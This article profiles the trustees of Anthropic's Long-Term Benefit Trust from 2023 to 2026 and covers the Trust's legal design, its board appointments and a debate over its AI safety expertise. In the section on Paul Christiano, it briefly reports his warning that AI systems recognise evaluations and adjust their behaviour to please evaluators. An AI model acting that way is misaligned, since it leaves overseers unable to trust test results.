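# The Trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, 2023 to 2026

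## What the Trust does and how its trustees are chosen

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of up to five people that elects a majority of the board of directors of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models. Its members, the trustees, own no stake in the company. Five people became trustees when Anthropic announced the Trust in September 2023, and four more had joined by late October 2026. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, according to a CNBC report reproduced in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Announcements*, the company filed the registration statement for its first public sale of shares, the S-1, with the US securities regulator on 26 October 2026 and began presenting the offering to investors on 10 November. The sale had not yet taken place by mid-November.

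Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. In an ordinary corporation, the directors answer to the stockholders, who alone can elect, remove and sue them. The directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and with a public purpose stated in its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits over the long term. The first certificate, from 2021, referred more vaguely to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", which Willison (2026) quotes from copies of the state's records.

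When Anthropic introduced the Trust, it argued that this legal form did not go far enough. It lets directors weigh the public's interest, but only stockholders can hold them accountable. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over price and terms, but the general public has no contract with it and so cannot charge it for harm. Anthropic expected AI to cause such harm on an unprecedented scale, from national security risks to economic disruption. It therefore created "a different kind of stockholder", one with votes but no financial stake.

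### From a committee to a trust

The plan for the Trust dates from 2021, soon after Anthropic was founded, when the company wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the investment documents for its Series A funding round. The committee was due to elect its first director in 2023, and until then Anthropic looked for weaknesses in the legal design and considered candidates. John Morley of Yale Law School and two partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, worked on the design with Noah Feldman and Seth Berman of Harvard Law School and Ethical Compass Advisors. When its Series C round closed, Anthropic amended its charter to create the Class T stock, which only the Trust may hold. It announced the Trust publicly in September 2023.

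*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, described the trust's legal form more fully than the company had. The three were Anthropic's outside counsel and were describing their own design. Most trusts exist for beneficiaries, as when a trustee manages money for somebody's children. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a "purpose trust", which has an aim instead of beneficiaries, and its aim is copied from Anthropic's own. The trustees must use their powers to see that the company combines its pursuit of profit with its public purpose and with the interests of those it affects. A Delaware trust institution, separate from the five voting trustees, serves as "Administrative Trustee", with narrow duties that keep the arrangement under Delaware law.

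A trust without beneficiaries has nobody with an obvious right to complain if the trustees neglect their duty. The trust agreement therefore lets Anthropic enforce it, along with groups of stockholders who have held a large enough share of the company for long enough. Morley and colleagues mention no such right for members of the public, although the trustees must consider the public's interests.

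### How the stock becomes power over the board

The holder of Class T stock elects the directors for certain board seats and can remove them, and no other stockholder votes on them. In 2023 the board had five seats, and the Trust's share was to rise from one to two and then to three as time passed or Anthropic reached fundraising milestones. Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years in any event. It said it started slowly because it wanted room to correct an experimental design and thought a young company works better with fewer parties involved in its governance.

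The board has since grown to seven seats, four of which belong to the Trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that draws on the certificate of incorporation, describes the other three. Holders of common stock elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Holders of voting preferred stock, which investors receive in funding rounds, elected Yasmin Razavi.

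Apart from those seats, the Class T stock gives the Trust very few rights. In 2023 it had a small financial claim on the company; in the S-1 it has no economic rights and no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic merged the Trust's 1,000 shares into one on 17 September 2026. The merger did not reduce the Trust's power over the board, because the Trust held all of the shares before and holds the only one now. The share has no expiry date.

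The public offering will leave the Trust's four board seats in place but change who controls the rest. Just before the sale closes, Anthropic will issue a single Class F share to a company owned by its seven co-founders. That share will carry 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters, including the election of every director whom the Trust does not choose. Together, the Trust and the founders will be able to fill the whole board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) rightly warns against adding their powers together as if they were shares of one vote, because the Class F share carries no vote on the Trust's directors and the Trust has no vote on the others. Under the interpretation in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), founders and employees acting together can overrule the Trust. The Class F share will lapse once the founders' company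 has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

The Trust's majority also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under the rules of Nasdaq, where Anthropic has applied to list. Controlled companies do not need an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. The Trust is independent of management, but its majority has let an executive take a role that Nasdaq would otherwise reserve for independent directors.

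### What trustees do and what directors do

The trustees decide who holds the Trust's seats on Anthropic's board, and they advise the board and the company's leaders, but they do not sit on the board themselves. The directors oversee the company and select its chief executive, who runs it with the rest of management. According to Popular AI, Anthropic expressly states in its S-1 that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. A trustee who dislikes how Anthropic tests or releases a model can say so and vote to replace directors, but cannot order a change.

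Anthropic expected from the outset that the Trust would focus on rare events with very large consequences rather than ordinary commercial decisions. As an example, Anthropic said the Trust could make sure that the company's leaders had reason to evaluate future models carefully for catastrophic risks, or to secure them against attack by a hostile state, when they would be tempted to reach the market first.

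To do this, the trustees need to know what is happening inside the company. A separate agreement entitles them to request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse for certain reasons, which, according to Morley and colleagues, include protecting customers' confidential information and a cost that would clearly exceed the request's benefit to the Trust. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain actions that could alter the company or its business, and loops gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares.

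Accounts differ on how much power that notice gives the Trust. In a Wall Street Journal article that Bilanz published in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), Theo Francis wrote that the Trust can block important decisions. Anthropic's announcement and its lawyers' account describe a right to notice but not a general veto. loops presumes that the notice exists so that the Trust can act through its directors, which fits the published terms better. Blocking a decision this way would depend on directors who owe duties to the whole company and may disagree with the trustees who elected them.

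Trustees have said little in public about how they use this position. In Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of a new director, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who has chaired the Trust since it began, described its role as appointing directors who will make sure that Anthropic balances its commitments to stockholders with its public mission. The Trust also contributed a two-page commentary to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year. The commentary follows Anthropic's assessment of its own progress under five headings, beginning with the technical problems of AI safety.

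### How a person becomes a trustee

After a year-long search and interview process, Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees: Jason Matheny, Kanika Bahl, Neil Buddy Shah, Paul Christiano and Zach Robinson. The company said it had looked for thoughtfulness, strong character and a deep understanding of AI's risks, benefits and likely course. The board was initially choosing the people who were meant to hold it accountable, which is hard to avoid when a company sets up such a body.

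From then on, the trustees chose new members. When a seat falls vacant, the sitting trustees look for a successor and elect one by a vote among themselves. They must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views, but nothing in the published description gives the company a veto. Morley and colleagues compare the method to how the directors of a hospital or other commercial nonprofit appoint their successors. New trustees must have no financial stake in Anthropic.

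Each term lasts one year. The lawyers' reason for keeping terms short was that trustees should re-evaluate one another often. Terms are renewable in practice, since Shah was still chair in October 2026, three years after he started. Annual renewal by colleagues makes it easy for the Trust to drop a member who contributes little, but it also means that a trustee who disagrees with the other four needs their votes every year to stay.

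The trustees elect new trustees, but must first consult Anthropic's directors, most of whom the trustees also elect. Neither stockholders nor the public can vote on trustees. This protects the Trust from investors who might want more compliant trustees, but it also means that the Trust's quality depends heavily on the choice of the first five trustees and on the judgment of those who followed.

Anthropic has repeated the main rule several times. When it announced a new trustee in January 2026, it said that existing trustees select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". On the cover of the S-1, it describes the trustees much as it did in 2023, as financially disinterested people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The cover neither confirms nor changes the method of election or the one-year term. Those provisions are in the trust agreement,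 which was private until the S-1 filing. On 7 October, loops complained that the agreement might contain other selection rules that outsiders could not see. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that less than three weeks later Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements as exhibits to the S-1. In any dispute about a trustee's election or term, the trust agreement now counts for more than the 2023 announcement.

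### The directors whom the Trust has chosen

The Trust elected its first director in 2024 and had chosen four by the spring of 2026.

| Director | Background | Joined the board | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | Co-founder of the software company Confluent | May 2024 | Resigned in May 2026 |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 | Lead independent director |
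| Chris Liddell | Former official in the Trump White House | February 2026 | Member of the safety and risk committee |
| Vas Narasimhan | Physician and chief executive of the drug company Novartis | 14 April 2026 | Member of the safety and risk committee |

Liddell's place in the table is an inference, because Anthropic did not say that the Trust had chosen him when it announced his appointment. loops worked it out by elimination, and Anthropic's statement when Narasimhan joined supports the conclusion. The company listed all seven board members and said that Trust-appointed directors now made up a majority. The two Amodeis and Razavi held the stockholders' seats, so the other four directors, including Liddell, had to be the Trust's.

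Narasimhan's appointment therefore fulfilled the 2023 promise. It gave the Trust its majority about two years and seven months after the announcement, within the four-year limit that would have run out in 2027. The original plan in the 2021 documents indicated a first director in 2023, but Kreps joined in 2024.

The Trust's majority on the board lasted less than seven weeks. Kreps stepped down in May 2026, and loops presumes the reason was a conflict of interest. His seat was still empty on 7 October, which left three directors from the Trust and three elected by stockholders. The Trust's directors could outvote the others if its fourth seat were filled. Until then, if the two groups vote against each other, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks the tie, provided that he sits on the board and has no conflict of interest in the matter.

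Nothing suggests that the board has divided this way, and directors need not vote with whoever elected them. The Trust also keeps its legal majority. In the S-1, Anthropic counts the Trust's directors as a majority of the board's "authorized members", which includes empty seats. The trustees can remedy the situation by electing a fourth director, though a "Voting Agreement" may constrain them. The certificate refers to this agreement, to which the Trust appears to be a party, and loops raised the possibility that it binds the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways.

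## The five founding trustees

Anthropic's board wanted its first trustees to have thoughtfulness, strong character and a deep understanding of AI. Outsiders can hardly check the first two qualities, but they can compare the third with each person's career. They can do the same with the four fields that, according to Anthropic, the trustees' backgrounds covered: AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In the 2023 announcement, the company gave only each trustee's name and job title and did not explain why it had preferred them to other candidates, so the likely reasons have to be inferred mostly from their earlier work.

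TIME gave a slightly different account in 2024, in which Anthropic's executives picked the trustees and the co-founders had three fields in mind, not including public policy. The difference over who picked the trustees matters little, since Dario and Daniela Amodei were both executives and directors. The omission of public policy may not matter much either, because the trustee with the most public policy experience was also the one who knew national security.

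All five were running nonprofit organizations when they joined, and all five kept those jobs. None was running a business or an investment firm.

### Neil Buddy Shah

Shah, the Trust's chair, trained as a physician but spent most of his career studying whether aid programs work. In 2011 he co-founded IDinsight, which runs trials and surveys for governments and charities in Africa and Asia to help them decide whether to expand, change or drop a program. He later became managing director of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors based on estimates of how much good an extra dollar would do at each. GiveWell is popular in effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence to decide how to do the most good.

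In 2022 he became chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative. It began two decades earlier by negotiating lower prices for HIV drugs, and it now helps governments in poorer countries buy medicines and run health services.

None of these jobs was about AI, but Shah had long experience judging evidence when large sums depended on it and working for people with no bargaining power of their own. The general public, as Anthropic described it when explaining why it wanted a Trust, is in a similar position. In January 2026, the company came closest to giving a reason for choosing a global health executive when it said the Trust's membership reflected AI's "significant implications for global health, international security and society as a whole" (Anthropic, 2026).

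Shah is the only founder still serving. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) listed the members on 21 October 2026 and identified him as chair and head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative. His colleagues must have renewed his term at least three times. He has been in office every time the Trust elected a director or a new trustee, so he is the only current member with firsthand knowledge of all those decisions. This gives him more influence than his single vote suggests, though neither he nor Anthropic has described how the trustees divide their work.

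### Jason Matheny

Matheny had the widest experience of the five. He started in public health, then became interested in disasters that could end human civilization. In a 2007 article, *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, he argued that even costly efforts to prevent extinction could be worth the money because they would protect everyone who might live later.

He then moved to the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, an agency that funds risky, long-range research for the US intelligence services, and directed it from 2015 to 2018. The programs he started there included a tournament in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events and were scored on their accuracy. In 2019 he founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which advises policymakers on AI and other technologies. He also sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial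 Intelligence, which Congress created to recommend a national strategy. After Joe Biden became president in 2021, Matheny held several senior White House posts on technology and national security. He left in 2022 to run the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the US military and other federal agencies.

Matheny's career covered national security and public policy almost completely, and it also touched AI safety. He was the first trustee to leave, stepping down in December 2023, about three months after Anthropic announced the Trust. The company said he wanted to preempt any conflict of interest with RAND's policy work.

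Anthropic did not specify which work it meant, but RAND's work on AI for the Biden administration is a likely example. RAND had supplied analyses of AI's dangers before Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023 that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Matheny would have been leading an institute that advised on such rules while helping to choose the directors of a company that had to follow them. Leaving was a reasonable way to resolve the conflict. It is less clear why the conflict did not rule him out earlier, since RAND was already advising the government on technology when he accepted the seat. The debate over the executive order may have made it look more serious than it had a few months before.

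His departure got little attention. At the end of May 2024, at least one close observer of Anthropic's governance still assumed he was a trustee.

### Paul Christiano

Christiano was the only founding trustee who had made his career in AI research. His field is alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He led the alignment work at OpenAI, where he was first author of the 2017 paper *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*.

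In that paper's method, a person watches two short clips of a system's behavior and picks the better one. A second model learns from many such choices to predict what people will prefer, and the original system then trains to get high scores from it. In one experiment, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time. A formula for a good backflip would have been very hard to write. AI companies later used the same approach, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, to turn language models into assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

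*Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) credits Christiano with inventing the method. That is fair as a short description, although the paper had six authors. Two of the others, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, later co-founded Anthropic, so the company's leaders knew Christiano's work firsthand when they were looking for trustees.

Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works mainly on alignment theory. It also had a team that tested new models for dangerous abilities. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released Claude in 2023, the team tested whether early versions could gain money and computing power and copy themselves without human help. The team became a separate organization, now called METR, in late 2023. Christiano therefore knew how to train a model, how an outsider might test one, and what such a test could miss.

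Christiano left the Trust in April 2024, after about seven months, to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department had recently set up the institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The institute was to develop tests for advanced AI and run some of them, and Christiano was to design and run tests for abilities that could threaten national security. He told TIME by email that he had resigned from the Trust before taking the government job. The conflict of interest was clearer than in Matheny's case, because Anthropic was one of the few companies whose models the institute was created to test. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to major new models before release.

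In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It still tests models, but with more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, July 2026) reported that the center's director had resigned after three months and that Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, would run it temporarily.

Christiano has since left government and again heads the Alignment Research Center. On 9 September 2026 he announced that he was also joining the board and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit parent of OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival. The committee oversees how OpenAI manages risk.

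Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he saw a meaningful risk of losing control of AI in the very near term, and that he did not think the AI industry was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He named OpenAI as part of that industry and added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices. He also wrote that the world should judge every AI developer by behavior and results that outsiders can verify. Patel reports that two months later Christiano put the chance of an AI capable of overthrowing the government within a year at one in three, if nobody slows development down.

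Christiano's statement shows that he is unwilling to rely on a developer's good intentions, but it is poor evidence of what he thought of Anthropic while he was a trustee. It did not single out the company, and he had left the Trust more than two years earlier. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he also warned that AI systems can recognize when somebody is testing them. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes him on this and reports his view that systems already adjust their behavior to what they think the evaluator wants. If he is right, a body like the Trust cannot rely on good test results alone from the company it oversees.

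### Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson

Bahl and Robinson stayed much longer and left together. Bahl was president and chief executive of Evidence Action, a charity that treats children for intestinal worms and supplies chlorine to make drinking water safe, mostly in Africa and South Asia. Before that, she worked at Results for Development, a nonprofit that advises on health and education in poorer countries, and earlier at the Clinton Health Access Initiative, which Shah now runs.

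Evidence Action takes ideas that have done well in trials and delivers them to millions of people. This sometimes fails. For example, the charity lent money to poor families in Bangladesh so that a family member could travel to find work in the hungry months before the harvest. Small trials had gone well, but when Evidence Action tested a much larger version, the loans no longer led more people to travel, and it closed the program in 2019. A trustee may one day have to tell a company that a promising plan has not worked, and Bahl had done this in her own organization. Like Shah, though, she had not made her career in AI.

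Robinson came from within the effective altruism movement. He had been chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of global health and AI safety. In September 2023 he was interim chief executive of Effective Ventures US, which provided a legal home for several of the movement's projects. He had taken over after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's biggest donors, and much of Robinson's job was dealing with the consequences of the collapse. In late 2023 Effective Ventures US and its British sister charity agreed to pay the FTX bankruptcy estate about $27 million, as much as they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Robinson then became head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's conferences and its main online forum.

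His expertise is the hardest of the five to categorize. He had run a charity through a legal and financial crisis, and he knew the people who fund and work on AI safety, but he was not an AI researcher. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity (And Its Own Untraditional Board)* said at least two trustees had connections to effective altruism and named him and Christiano. Shah, who had worked at GiveWell, clearly had such connections too.

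On 21 January 2026, Anthropic announced that Bahl and Robinson "have concluded their terms as Trustees". They had served for about two years and four months. The announcement was mainly about a new trustee and gave no further reason for their departure. The phrase could mean that the two did not want another term or that their colleagues did not offer them one. Anthropic did not say in 2023 exactly when the first terms began, so the date does not help show which is right. For Matheny and Christiano, the company had named a specific conflict or a new job. It named neither for Bahl and Robinson, and both were still in posts they had held for some time.

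Everyone's farewell remarks were complimentary. Bahl wrote that she was impressed by how seriously Anthropic's leaders took safety and social benefit. Robinson said he was impressed by how far their commitment had endured as the company grew. Daniela Amodei said the Trust "would not be where it is today without them", and Shah thanked them for building it from the ground up and for helping to appoint Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings to the board. These remarks make an open quarrel less likely, but people usually write this way in a farewell that the company publishes, so they are weak evidence of how the Trust and Anthropic got along in private.

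### How the five compared with the four fields

Together, the founders covered all four fields that Anthropic had named, but very unevenly. The first two departures removed most of the expertise in three of those fields.

| Field | Founders with substantial experience | Founders remaining after April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Christiano, and Matheny from the policy side | None, though Robinson knew the field as a funder |
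| National security | Matheny | None |
| Public policy | Matheny | Shah and Bahl, in global health |
| Social enterprise | Shah, Bahl and Robinson | Shah, Bahl and Robinson |

"Social enterprise" is a loose term, usually for a business that sells something and uses the money for a social purpose. Shah, Bahl and Robinson ran charities that depended largely on donors, so Anthropic seems to have meant the nonprofit sector in general.

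The third quality the board sought was a deep understanding of AI. Of the five people Anthropic presented as having it, only Christiano and Matheny had careers that demonstrated it, and both had left within eight months. For the other three, the evidence is mostly the board's own assessment. They may well have shown this understanding in their interviews, and a person can understand a technology's likely effects without having built it.

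The Trust did not replace either of them until June 2025. For about fourteen months it consisted of Shah, Bahl and Robinson. TIME reported in May 2024 that the Trust would gain its second board seat in July and its third in November, so it was due to gain the right to choose a majority of Anthropic's board while it had no specialist in AI safety or national security. Kreps and Hastings joined the board in this period, although the search that led to Kreps may have begun before Christiano left.

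How much this mattered depends on the trustees' main task. If it is to find good directors, Shah, Bahl and Robinson were well suited to it, because they had all hired executives, run organizations and worked with boards. They could also ask Anthropic for information and resources when they needed help with a technical question.

But Anthropic had given the Trust a second task. In 2023 the company adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for testing and securing more capable models, and promised in it to share the results of its safety evaluations promptly with both the board and the Trust. A designated employee was also to report to them every quarter on the company's compliance with the policy, including any deficiencies. A reader without technical training can follow such a report, but will find it much harder to notice that an important test is missing or that a reassuring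 result comes from a weak experiment. Christiano was the founding trustee best equipped to notice such problems, but he served for only the first seven months.

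## The trustees appointed since 2025

In the spring of 2025 the trustees were still Shah, Bahl and Robinson. The trustees have since chosen four more: a foreign policy expert, a former judge, an economist and an astrophysicist. All four had held public office or advised the US government, as Matheny had before them.

Anthropic explained these choices more fully than the first five. Every announcement included praise from Dario or Daniela Amodei and a few sentences from the new trustee. These statements are good evidence of what the company wanted to emphasize, but weaker evidence of what the trustees discussed before voting.

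### Richard Fontaine

Fontaine joined in June 2025, almost two years after the founding trustees, though some accounts list him among them. He is chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute that studies defense and foreign policy. Earlier he worked at the State Department, on the National Security Council staff, and in Congress, where he advised Senator John McCain. He also spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, a panel of outside experts who advise the secretary of defense.

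When Anthropic announced the appointment, Shah said that Fontaine's security experience would help the trustees guide the company as AI grew more powerful. Dario Amodei said he had long believed that democracies must keep their lead in responsible AI development, and that Fontaine would help with decisions affecting "the global balance of power". In the same week, Anthropic introduced Claude models built for US national security agencies, so the company was beginning to sell to institutions that Fontaine knew from experience.

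Fontaine filled the gap in national security expertise that Matheny had left eighteen months earlier. Matheny had worked on technology and on disasters that could end civilization, while Fontaine is better known for his work on alliances and great-power rivalry, including a 2024 book with Robert Blackwill on America's slow response to the rise of China.

In his own statement, Fontaine said companies had to consider how AI would affect security, jobs and human relationships. He called the Trust "a valuable mechanism to help Anthropic's leadership navigate critical decisions". That description fits advising better than overseeing, although trustees are supposed to do both.

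### Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar

Cuéllar's appointment was announced on 21 January 2026, together with the departures of Bahl and Robinson. He had been a justice of the Supreme Court of California, led Stanford's institute for international studies, and served in three presidential administrations. When he joined the Trust, he was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy research organization, and chair of the board of the Hewlett Foundation, a large charitable funder.

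Cuéllar had the closest connection to AI safety of the four newcomers. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Newsom then asked a group of academics to propose a better approach. Cuéllar led the group with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders test models, and that the law protect employees who report dangers. California passed a law along these lines a few months later, with Anthropic's support.

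Shah's reasons for choosing Cuéllar were mostly geopolitical. Anthropic quoted Shah as saying AI was reshaping the balance of power between nations and that governments were adopting it rapidly. Daniela Amodei was most impressed by his ability to work across law, government, universities and technology. Cuéllar spoke of combining the energy of private business with civic responsibility, and said the Trust was a thoughtful way to keep decisions about AI "grounded in the broader public interest".

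He left in August 2026, after less than seven months, to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

### Ben Bernanke

Bernanke, who joined on 9 July 2026, is the best known of the nine trustees. He chaired the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, from 2006 to 2014 and led it through the 2008 financial crisis. Before that he was an economist at Princeton, where he studied the Great Depression. He argued that bank failures were a major reason the Depression was so deep and long, because when a bank closed, its knowledge of local borrowers was lost and sound businesses could no longer get loans. He shared the 2022 Nobel Prize in economics for this work.

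Anthropic (2026) justified Bernanke's appointment by the size of AI's likely economic effects, which Daniela Amodei said might exceed those of any other technology in modern history. She expected his judgment to help the company anticipate AI's effects on workers and economies. Her brother Dario had warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Bernanke's research was about banks and credit rather than automation, so he can probably help more with how institutions behave in a crisis than with which jobs will disappear.

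Bernanke described the Trust's purpose more directly than Fontaine had. He said that AI could have an enormous range of outcomes, depending partly on "the institutions we build around it", and that Anthropic's structure was an attempt to make the benefits far outweigh the risks. Anthropic also used firmer wording than in its previous two announcements, where it had said that the Trust helps the company achieve its mission. It now called the Trust a body that "works to hold Anthropic to its mission" and a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. The Trust had gained its majority of board seats in April, between the second and third announcements.

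Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft registration statement in June, and some reporters connected the appointment to the coming sale of shares. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*, called Bernanke a rare heavyweight for a structure that critics still questioned. 杨's *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic治理机构，参与监督AI风险与公共利益*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, suggested that Anthropic wanted to show investors that its governance was sound. This is plausible, since large investors know who Bernanke is. But the Trust had also had two empty seats since January and needed to fill them regardless of the company's plans.

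### Christopher Stubbs

Stubbs joined on 21 October 2026, five days before Anthropic filed its S-1. He is a professor of physics and astronomy at Harvard and was its dean of science from 2018 to 2024. In the late 1990s, he belonged to one of the two teams that discovered that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Both teams found that distant exploding stars were fainter, and therefore farther away, than they would be if the expansion were slowing. Before drawing their conclusion, they had to rule out more ordinary explanations, such as dust dimming the light. Stubbs later led a larger supernova survey, ESSENCE, and was the first project scientist of what became the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile.

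He is also a member of JASON, an independent group of scientists advising the US government on defense and technology. Kahn reports that Daniela Amodei praised him for following evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field", while Shah cited his experience leading large projects across universities, government and the national laboratories. Anthropic also mentioned his recent writing about how other scientists may be unable to reproduce AI-assisted research if a model gives different answers to the same question.

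Until October, Stubbs was the senior adviser on generative AI to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, where he helped secure access to Claude and other models, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). The faculty's dean announced Stubbs's departure less than three weeks before Stubbs joined the Trust. His successor as adviser, Douglas Finkbeiner, had spent the previous year on leave working with Anthropic.

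In Anthropic's announcement, Stubbs said he uses AI in his research every day and has had to face hard questions about it as a teacher. He added that, as a grandfather, he wanted to help make sure AI benefits humanity in the long term. He did not say how he saw a trustee's job, and he referred the Crimson's questions to Anthropic.

### Seats filled and seats empty

The Trust has room for five trustees but has had five for only about three months, at the very beginning.

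| Date | Change | Seats filled | Seats empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic announces the five founders | 5 | 0 |
| December 2023 | Matheny leaves | 4 | 1 |
| April 2024 | Christiano leaves | 3 | 2 |
| June 2025 | Fontaine joins | 4 | 1 |
| 21 January 2026 | Cuéllar joins, Bahl and Robinson leave | 3 | 2 |
| 9 July 2026 | Bernanke joins | 4 | 1 |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves | 3 | 2 |
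| 21 October 2026 | Stubbs joins | 4 | 1 |

The member lists reporters published in July and October match these totals. Two seats were empty for about fourteen months from April 2024, for five and a half months in the first half of 2026, and for about eleven weeks before Stubbs joined. These periods add up to about 22 of the Trust's first 37 months.

All four directors the Trust has appointed to Anthropic's board joined while it had only three trustees. The trustees were Shah, Bahl and Robinson when Kreps and Hastings joined, and Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar when Liddell and Narasimhan joined. If a simple majority is enough to elect a director, two trustees could have decided each appointment. The trustees may well have agreed on all four, but having five trustees protects better against one person's mistake or favoritism than having three.

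According to 杨, Anthropic said in July that it would add one more trustee. Cuéllar left a few weeks later, so the Trust needed two, and Stubbs filled only one of the seats. None of the Anthropic announcements from 26 October to 10 November named a fifth trustee, so the other seat was probably still empty when the company went public on 19 November.

### The dispute over expertise in AI safety

Two days after Anthropic filed its S-1, Mowshowitz wrote that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' careers support his view. Nobody who has joined since Christiano left has worked on alignment, Christiano's field. Fontaine and Cuéllar worked on AI policy, Bernanke studied banks, and Stubbs is a scientist who uses AI. By November 2026 the Trust had gone more than two and a half years without a member who had done technical research on AI safety.

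AI safety also includes work on laws and institutions, and by that broader definition Cuéllar would count as an expert, but he was a trustee for less than seven months. Fontaine can easily get advice from the AI safety researchers at his institute, though that does not make him a specialist.

This fits awkwardly with how Anthropic and its lawyers have described the Trust. In 2023 Morley and colleagues called its members "a group of experts in AI and ethics", which few people would call Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs. Anthropic still listed AI safety first among the trustees' four fields on the cover of its S-1 in 2026. The sentence is not false, because Anthropic wrote only that it "intended" the Trust to have this expertise, but an investor would reasonably expect at least one trustee to be an AI safety specialist.

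The directors don't make up for the gap either. KSL names Narasimhan and Liddell as the members of the board's safety and risk committee, and neither is an AI researcher. Dario Amodei has done AI safety research, but he is the chief executive the board is supposed to oversee.

OpenAI, by contrast, chose Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor who studies how to attack and defend AI models, to chair the Safety and Security Committee that Christiano joined. An agreement with California's attorney general lets this committee halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). The Trust has no such power, so its members have less need to judge a particular model, but they do need to recognize directors who can judge one.

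Well before Mowshowitz wrote, Anthropic had explained why it wanted a broader membership. When it appointed Fontaine, it said AI would change far more than technology or business, including "the basic functioning of democratic institutions". When it appointed Bernanke, it said it wanted trustees with expertise in a wide range of areas. On this view, a Trust made up of AI researchers would understand the models but might misjudge their effects on labor markets, alliances or health systems.

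The argument is good, and it follows from the original case for the Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists the effects on outsiders that most worried or encouraged the company: national security risks, large-scale economic disruption, fundamental threats to humanity, and enormous benefits to health and safety. Fontaine now covers national security, Bernanke economic disruption, and Shah health and safety. No trustee specializes in threats to humanity, which Matheny and Christiano had both worked on. The list therefore supports a broad membership, but one that includes an AI safety researcher.

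Another reason to appoint people who have run public institutions is that they have skills alignment research doesn't teach. In the rare emergencies for which Anthropic designed the Trust, trustees may have to act on incomplete information against the wishes of people with a great deal of money at stake. Bernanke has done this as chair of the Federal Reserve. In September 2008, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the Fed agreed to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG to stop its collapse from spreading. Cuéllar spent years as a judge, and judges regularly have to decide between experts who know more than they do.

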